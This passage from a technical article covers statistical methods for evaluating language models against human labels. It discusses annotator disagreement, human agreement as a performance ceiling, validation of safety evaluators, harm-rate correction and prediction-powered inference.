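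Average accuracy also hides how much accuracy varies with annotator disagreement. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), the accuracy of language models fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. The models are old, but the majority label is hard for any model to predict when a different group of annotators could easily have chosen another.

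Some disagreement comes from vague instructions and goes away when a team rewrites them. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models do the same. All but one older model agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and people and models mostly disagreed about the same texts. Clarifying a vague set of instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models.

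They conclude that a disagreement with a human label shouldn't automatically count as a model error. This seems right for ambiguous texts, but their results can't rule out errors that people and models share. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, also helped write the instructions, which may have made them easier for it to follow.

### Experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref

The distribution of judgements also depends on whom the team hires. In the August 2026 preprint on MultiPref mentioned earlier, Jha found that experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of the 2,885 comparisons where each group was internally unanimous, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. On MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, its creators and recruited experts differed on 30.5% of 246 comparisons and picked opposite winners on 8.5%.

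Chance could explain much of this, because MultiPref has only two people from each pool per item. If 82% of experts and 82% of crowdworkers preferred the same response on every item, a unanimous expert pair and a unanimous crowdworker pair would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. Jha doesn't report how often randomly formed pairs would pick opposite winners, so it is hard to tell how much the two populations differ.

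The 2,885 comparisons are also only 27.6% of the dataset, and probably the easier ones, so Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum. But the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all comparisons, and the share of opposite winners in the full dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on how one treats those disagreements.

Restricting a test to unanimous items also usually inflates a model's measured accuracy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), an automated grader matched the majority vote of three annotators on 93.3% of unanimous items but only 78.6% of those split two to one.

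Jha then asked three language models to judge up to 2,500 comparisons each, showing them the responses in both orders. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference in points (95% interval) | Difference with the planned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 (3.4 to 10.3) | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) | 4.3 |
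| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) | 2.2 |

The first three columns of results cover only comparisons on which the judge gave the same answer in both orders. The last column includes all comparisons and uses the main method, which Jha chose in advance. With that method, two of the three intervals touch zero, so the evidence for a preference for the crowd is weaker than it appears from the larger figures.

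A judge might agree more with crowdworkers because their majority labels contain less noise. Under the agreement formula, two references with accuracies q₁ and q₂ produce a gap of (2a − 1)(q₁ − q₂), which should be widest for the most accurate judge. Jha used consistency as a sign of quality and found the opposite. The gap was widest for the judge that most often reversed its choice when the order changed, and narrowest for the most consistent judge. Jha therefore dropped this explanation, although three judges are too few to settle the matter. The judges may instead have learned from crowdworkers' preferences during training, but Jha had no information about their training data.

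Cheng and colleagues found that whether language models agreed more with the more expert or less expert annotators varied by task. They compared three annotators who had helped to develop the instructions with three who had only read them. The models mostly agreed more with those who had only read the instructions when classifying the intent of customer-service messages, and more with those who had helped to develop them when judging whether a product description conveyed a sense of connectedness.

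Despite the disagreements on MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers ranked its six language models in the same order. This is weak evidence that larger rankings would also match. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed places in 28% of the resamples. With ten models spread over the same range of scores, the estimated chance of such a change is 86%.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

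If errors are independent, a model that makes fewer errors than human annotators will agree with them more often than they agree with each other. Two annotators who are each right 85% of the time agree on 74.5% of items, while a model with 90% accuracy agrees with each of them on 78%. Agreement between two people is therefore not the highest score a model can reach, although researchers often treat it that way.

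A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, even when an item has no correct answer. If 70% of annotators prefer y₁ and 30% prefer y₂, two random annotators agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but a model that always chooses y₁ agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed this in simulations. Two artificial annotators chose between two labels at random, with probabilities that depended on one feature of the item. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 of their labels reached an average F1 score of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. The model's lead grew when one annotator was stricter than the other, because its answers fell between theirs and were closer to each annotator's than the two annotators'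 were to each other. The model could still score lower than the annotators if it lacked a feature they used, especially if its own answers were noisy.

People can exceed this supposed ceiling too. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelling hate speech had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.47 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An expert who judged a tenth of the same items had an average kappa of 0.65 with the crowdworkers.

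Agreement with a random annotator has a ceiling, which is the average share of people who choose the most popular answer on each item. Estimates of this ceiling from a few labels per item are too high on average. With three annotators on the 70–30 item, the largest observed share is 100% when they are unanimous and 67% otherwise, which averages 79% instead of 70%.

Inoshita found that estimates of the unavoidable error depend heavily on the choice of correction. In a dataset of emotion labels with about 3.4 annotators per text, the estimates ranged from 20% to 39%. A standard classifier had an error of 39%, so it could appear either far from the best achievable accuracy or already at it.

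### Comparing people and models with the same reference

Either people or a model can score higher, depending on the reference they are scored against. The table shows the expected agreement for an annotator who is 85% accurate and a model that is 90% accurate, assuming that errors are independent and all annotators are equally accurate.

| Reference | Annotator | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One other annotator | 74.5% | 78.0% |
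| Majority of three, including the annotator | 87.3% | 85.1% |
| Majority of three other annotators | 80.7% | 85.1% |

In the second row, the annotator seems better than the model because one of the three votes is their own. The effect is even clearer if everyone guesses by flipping a coin. Each of the three annotators then agrees with the majority 75% of the time, while an outsider agrees with it 50% of the time.

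*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) appears to inflate its "upper bound" by comparing a single annotator's answers with an aggregate that includes them. Inflated scores can also make a majority seem to represent some annotators better than it does. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) reports that 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority when labelling disgust, even though the majority included their own votes.

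The opposite mistake is to score the model against the majority or average judgement but score people against one another. In the table, this would compare 85.1% with 74.5% and more than double the model's true lead of 5 points. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) reports that a model's ratings of scientific figures were within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while pairs of people were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. For its least reliable scale, which concerns captions, the paper warns against interpreting this as superhuman performance.

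*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. Its automated judge correlated at 0.70 with the average of four annotators, while each annotator correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. The comparison still slightly favors the judge, because an average of four people is less noisy than an average of three.

Dividing the annotators into disjoint halves gives everyone the same reference. In version B, a team would:

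1. Divide the ten annotators at random into two groups of five.
2. Take the majority label of the first group as the reference for each item.
3. Score the model and each member of the second group against that reference.
4. Swap the groups, repeat the procedure with other divisions (there are 126), and average the results.

No annotator is then scored against a reference that includes their own label. With the accuracies from the table, a single annotator would score 83% and the model 88%. The team could also score the second group's majority label, which would reach 95%. The model is therefore better than one annotator but worse than a panel of five. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) makes the same distinction by reporting how well one person matches the average of the rest and how well one half of the annotators matches the other.

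Disjoint halves also prevent a team from estimating and testing a ceiling on the same labels. Inoshita uses one half to predict the most popular answer and the other half to score that prediction. With only a few labels, the estimated ceiling is too low instead of too high. On the 70–30 item, the majority of three annotators picks the less popular answer 22% of the time, so it agrees with a new annotator 61% of the time on average, below the true ceiling of 70%. A good model could exceed 61% without being superhuman. Inoshita treats any score above the estimated ceiling as a warning that the estimate is too low, that test labels have leaked, or that the model and the ceiling have different targets.

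Splitting the test panel doesn't remove its overlap with the training annotators. A reward model trained on all ten annotators may have learned the errors of both halves, a limitation Inoshita acknowledges for classifiers trained on public datasets. The team would need a third group whose labels it uses only for training. With ten people, that might mean four for training, three for the reference and three for comparison, so recruiting new annotators for the test would usually be better.

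## Validating safety evaluators and estimating harm rates

If a safety evaluator flags 8% of a chatbot's outputs as harmful, the true share could be 4% or 12%, depending on how often it misses harmful outputs and flags harmless ones. A team can estimate both error rates from human labels and use them to correct the 8%. The calculations below assume that the annotators have resolved their disagreements, so that each output has one reference label, and that the team chose the evaluator's threshold using other data.

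### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the evaluator flags. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. Accuracy mixes the two in proportions that depend on the harm rate θ:

accuracy = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × specificity.

If 1% of outputs are harmful, an evaluator that never flags anything is 99% accurate. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 is only about 95% accurate, even though it flags 8 of the 10 harmful outputs in every 1,000. It also flags about 50 harmless ones, so only 14% of its flags are correct.

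In published validations, automated evaluators that agree with human labels at similar rates can make very different errors. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) succeed. *SARSteer* (2025) tests a defence for models that accept audio, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a method of safety training. All three compare an automated evaluator with human labels.

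| Validation | Labelled responses | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 600 | 89.0% | 76.4% | 97.7% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 90.8% | 98.4% | 86.3% |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200 | 93.0% | 88.4% | 98.9% |

If 5% of outputs were harmful, the first evaluator would flag 6% of them and the second 18%. The agreement rates also depend on the mix of responses in each sample. The error rates in the first row imply that about 41% of the 600 responses were successful jailbreaks. If only 5% were, the same evaluator would agree with people 96.6% of the time and still miss almost a quarter of the jailbreaks.

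A false-negative rate is the share of harmful responses that an evaluator misses. *SARSteer* divides its 3 misses by all 500 responses, which gives 0.6%, but only 186 of those responses were harmful, so the rate is 1.6%.

The sensitivity in the last row is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers selected 100 responses that the evaluator had classified as unsafe and 100 that it had classified as safe. People judged 99 of the "unsafe" responses and 13 of the "safe" ones to be unsafe. Suppose the evaluator normally flags 10% of outputs as unsafe and these shares still hold. The harmful outputs that it flags then make up 0.10 × 0.99 = 9.9% of all outputs, and those it misses make up 0.90 × 0.13 = 11.7%, so its sensitivity is only 9.9 / (9.9 + 11.7) ≈ 46%. Sampling by verdict is a good way to find errors, but the team has to weight the results by how common each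 verdict is.

### Too few harmful examples

Suppose an evaluator flags all of the 60 harmful outputs in a test. Its miss rate x could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − x)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so x = 4.9%.

That bound assumes 60 independent examples. If they come from six jailbreak templates with ten outputs each and ρ is about 0.22, the design effect is 3, the effective sample size is 20, and the bound rises to about 14%. The team has to get the design effect from other data, because with no misses all the scores in this test are identical, so the clustered standard error is zero and every bootstrap resample gives a miss rate of zero.

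The evaluator would have to flag 299 independent harmful outputs without a miss to show that its miss rate is below 1%. If 1% of outputs are harmful, people would have to read about 30,000 random outputs to find that many. Most teams therefore collect harmful examples deliberately, for instance by trying to provoke the chatbot.

The VERA-MH study of suicide risk, described earlier, is unusual because its interval allows for some clustering. Bentley and colleagues resampled whole conversations, which accounts for the correlation between the five grades in each one. But the 90 conversations use only ten user profiles, with nine conversations per profile. If agreement has an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within a profile, the design effect is 1.8, and the interval around the alpha of 0.81 should be about ±0.08 rather than roughly ±0.06.

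The interval doesn't cover variation between clinicians either. The clinicians received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations, which probably made their judgements more alike than those of clinicians elsewhere. Their agreement with one another (0.77) isn't comparable with the evaluator's 0.81, because the researchers scored only the evaluator against a consensus.

### Correcting a harm rate

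The evaluator's flags include the harmful outputs that it catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The expected share of flagged outputs is therefore

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms with θ gives p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity, and therefore

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Its denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to harm.

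Suppose an evaluator flags 80 of 1,000 outputs. The team also has 200 human-labelled examples from earlier red-teaming of the chatbot. The evaluator flagged 16 of the 20 harmful examples and left 171 of the 180 harmless ones unflagged, so its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95. The corrected harm rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 = 4.0%, half the raw rate of 8%.

The variance of the corrected rate has three sources. With n automated verdicts, m₁ harmful examples and m₀ harmless ones, it is approximately

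[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J².

Here the standard error is 2.4 points. Specificity contributes 74% of the variance, the flag rate 22% and sensitivity only 4%, even though the sensitivity estimate comes from 20 examples. When harm is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the result more than a large error in the miss rate, because the false-alarm rate applies to almost all outputs. If the human labels have a design effect of 2, the standard error rises to 3.2 points.

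The correction isn't always worth making. When 20% of outputs are harmful, this evaluator's misses and false alarms cancel, so the raw rate is unbiased and correcting it would only raise the standard error from 1.3 to 3.4 points. The correction is also impossible when J is zero. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) compared an earlier version of the evaluator with 15 clinicians, who rated the chatbot's behaviour "Actively Damaging" 7% of the time. The evaluator never used that rating, so its sensitivity and J were both 0, and no formula could recover the 7% from its verdicts.

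Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an interval that performs better in small samples. They add one success and one failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the count of flags, before applying the formulas. They also shift the interval's centre slightly and cut off values below 0% or above 100%. For the worked case, the interval runs from 0% to 8.8%. In simulations with 200 human labels, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, its coverage was close to 95% at every true rate, while intervals around the raw rate had almost no coverage at most rates.

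They also propose a way to divide the human labels. After a pilot of about ten examples of each kind, the team aims for a ratio of harmless to harmful examples of

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)).

In the worked case, the rule gives a ratio of harmless to harmful examples of 5.75, or about 170 to 30, with a standard error of 2.5 points. An equal split would give a standard error of 3.0 points. The original split of 180 and 20 is slightly better than the rule's because the rule is an approximation for accurate evaluators and uses the 8% flag rate, whereas the exact answer depends on the 4% harm rate.

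### When human labels alone are better

If people can label 200 outputs, they could simply label a random sample and report the harmful share. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rate has a lower variance than this, assuming an unlimited supply of automated verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the correction wins in large samples only when θ lies within

½ ± √(½ − 1/(4(2q − 1)²)).

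| Sensitivity and specificity | Harm rates at which the correction wins |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | None |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

For a harm rate of 4%, both would have to be about 0.97. None of the seven language models tested as judges of Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

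A different advantage of the correction is that its human-labelled examples don't have to be representative. In the worked case, 10% of the labelled examples are harmful because the team went looking for harm, so the labels alone would give a badly wrong harm rate. The correction needs only the two error rates, and stays valid if they are the same in both sets of outputs.

### Prediction-powered inference

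With a random sample of human labels, a team can use the automated verdicts more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the evaluator's flag rate on the unlabelled outputs and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones:

θ̂ = p̂ − average of (verdict − label),

where both verdict and label are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the evaluator flags 8% of the unlabelled outputs, and its flag rate on the labelled ones is 4 points higher than the human rate, the estimate is 4%.

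A refinement, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead:

θ̂ = human rate + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled outputs − flag rate on labelled outputs).

If the labelled sample contains unusually many flagged outputs, it probably also contains too many harmful ones, and the second term lowers the estimate. The number λ sets the size of this adjustment. With λ = 0 the team uses only human labels, and with λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the evaluator is biased.

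Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be with yes-or-no labels from a random sample. Their variance formulas give the following standard errors for an evaluator like the one in the worked case, with a true harm rate of 4%, 1,000 automated verdicts and 200 human labels on an additional random sample.

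| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 2.4 |
| PPI | 1.9 |
| Human labels alone | 1.4 |
| PPI++ with the best λ (0.33) | 1.2 |

Ordinary PPI gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone, because the evaluator's many false alarms add more noise than information. PPI++ does slightly better than the labels alone. Its estimate is as precise as one from 265 human labels, so the 1,000 automated verdicts add as much precision as 65 more labels would.

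Clustering reduces even this benefit, because the evaluator's verdicts help predict whether an output is harmful but not whether a particular annotator is strict. If ten annotators each supply 20 of the 200 labels and ρ is 0.05, the standard error is 1.9 points with human labels alone and 1.8 with PPI++. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes extending the theory to clustered data as an important next step, so for now a team would have to combine PPI++ with a clustered standard error or a bootstrap that resamples annotators.

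PPI has other limits in small datasets:

- **Rare misses.** In the example, the evaluator misses harm in 0.8% of outputs, so 200 random labels contain 1.6 misses on average and none at all in 20% of samples. When there are none, PPI gives an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to choose what people should label, reports severe undercoverage on a dataset of rare events.
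- **Fitting and correcting with the same labels.** Some versions of PPI first train a predictor on the human labels. In simulations for *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), with 200 labels among 2,000 cases, nominal 95% intervals had a coverage of 87.1% when the same labels served both purposes. Cross-fitting, which predicts each case with a model trained on other cases, raised this to 94.0%. With 400 labels, the coverage was 93.6% and 95.0%.
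- **Unrepresentative labels.** If the team applied these methods to its deliberately collected examples, of which 10% are harmful, PPI would give an average estimate of 5.5% and PPI++ about 8%, when the true rate is 4%.

The sensitivity and specificity correction is therefore better for labels that a team collected by looking for harm, and PPI++ is better for labels from a random sample.

### How many human reviews are needed

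Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same idea into a formula for planning. The evaluator judges all N outputs, and people review a random n of them. Let n* be the number of reviews that the team would need without an evaluator, and R² the squared correlation between the prediction and the human rating. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

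With 2,000 automated ratings and an R² of 0.70, 65 human reviews are enough to match the precision of 200 human reviews alone. More automated ratings would reduce the 65 by at most five, because the number of human reviews needed can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60.

An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach when harm is rare. The evaluator in the worked case has an R² of 0.29 at a harm rate of 4%, so with the same 2,000 automated ratings the team would need about 146 reviews instead of the 65 needed at 0.70. With the same sensitivity and specificity, R² would be 0.58 if half the outputs were harmful and 0.10 if 1% were. An evaluator that looks valuable on a balanced benchmark may therefore save few reviews when harm is rare.

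A team can further reduce the number of reviews it needs by concentrating them on outputs where the evaluator predicts human judgements poorly. Kim gives an example with two types of output, 500 of each, where R² is 0.8 for one type and 0.3 for the other. The best plan takes 33 reviews of the first type and 61 of the second, for a total of 94. Reviewing both types at the same rate would take about 101. The savings in Kim's other examples range from about 2% to 12.9%.

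Dividing the outputs by the evaluator's verdict helps more when harm is rare. Suppose the evaluator in the worked case judges 1,200 outputs and flags 96. On average, 40% of the flagged outputs are harmful, compared with 0.9% of the rest, so reviewing a flagged output is much more informative. The best use of 200 reviews is to label about 63 flagged outputs and 137 unflagged ones, then weight the two harm rates by each group's share of all outputs. This gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for PPI++ on a random sample. But there is about a 30% chance that none of the 137 unflagged outputs will be harmful, so the interval should still allow for missed harm even if the sample contains none.

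Kim's formula needs an estimate of R² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates R², the formula gives too few reviews. The formula also treats one person's rating as correct. If ten annotators do all the reviews and ρ is 0.05, the effective sample size can't reach 200, however many outputs they or the evaluator judge.

### Using one system's error rates for another

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure an evaluator's sensitivity and specificity once and use them for every chatbot. But a new chatbot may write responses that are easier or harder to judge. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting bias in large samples:

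bias = [θ(sens_new − sens_old) + (1 − θ)(spec_old − spec_new)] / J_old.

In the worked case, suppose the true harm rate is 4% but specificity on the new chatbot is 0.97 instead of 0.95. The bias is 0.96 × (−0.02)/0.75, or −2.6 points, so the corrected rate is 1.4%. If specificity stayed at 0.95 and sensitivity halved from 0.80 to 0.40, the bias would be smaller, at −2.1 points.

Differences of this size occur in real safety evaluations. The evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cyber security. Its false-alarm rate was 7.6% for chemical threats and 2.3% overall. If a team used the overall error rates to correct results on chemical threats, it would estimate a jailbreak rate of about 7% for a model that was never jailbroken.

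Comparisons between models are even more fragile. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge answers to MMLU-Pro biology questions, which have known correct answers. When Mistral Large was the judge, J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
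|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse without indicating any uncertainty about its direction. Only PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval still missed the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference in J between models, with intervals. This check would have revealed the problem in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically equal.

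For AI agents, task length may be one cause of such differences. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three automated judges that decided whether web agents had succeeded. The judges' sensitivity to success was between 84% and 88% for the shortest third of runs, but between 18% and 48% for the longest third. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun that analysis, and longer runs may differ in other ways too.

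In their simulations with four agents, correcting every agent with the same error rates produced biases of up to 24.5 points, even though the average error rates were known exactly. The 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random human audits of each agent's own runs reduced the largest bias to less than 0.3 points and raised coverage to about 94% to 95%. These agents were partly synthetic, but the audit gives an unbiased estimate for any agent, however wrong the evaluator is, if the team knows each run's chance of being audited. A team that checks the results repeatedly and stops once they look decisive needs a different kind of interval. In simulations with a check after each of 3,000 runs, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate at every check only 53.5% of the time. A confidence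 sequence, a wider interval designed for repeated checks, did so 99.5% of the time.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests a cheaper check, which is to calibrate the evaluator once and then use a few human labels from each new system to test whether its average prediction error is still zero. With so few labels, though, the test can miss a large error. In the worked case, 50 labels give the average error a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the check would reliably detect only errors of about 6.5 points or more, which is larger than the harm rate itself.

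### Correlated automated verdicts

The calculation of the flag rate's share of the variance treats the 1,000 automated verdicts as independent. They may not be if the evaluator judges several outputs in one prompt, which saves money because the instructions appear only once. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three language models the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, with a new random order each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions also depended on its decisions two and three places earlier, and it was less likely to accept the first proposal in a batch.

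All three models were stricter in some batches than in others. On the log-odds scale, the variance between batches was 0.45 for Gemini, 1.17 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.42 for Claude. Suppose a safety evaluator judges outputs 30 at a time, flags 8% of them and has a between-batch variance of 0.45. If the outputs are otherwise equally likely to be flagged, the design effect is about 2, and the standard error in the worked case rises from 2.4 to 2.7 points.

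A team that judges outputs in batches should therefore resample whole batches in its bootstrap, as Li and Ding do. It should also measure sensitivity and specificity in batches of the same size and mix, because an evaluator influenced by its previous verdicts may make different errors when harmful examples are common. Li and Ding show that, even with random ordering, comparing average verdicts between two groups of items can remain biased however many batches the team runs, because the same shift in strictness changes the acceptance rate of borderline items more than that of clear ones. Judging every output in a separate prompt avoids these effects but costs more.
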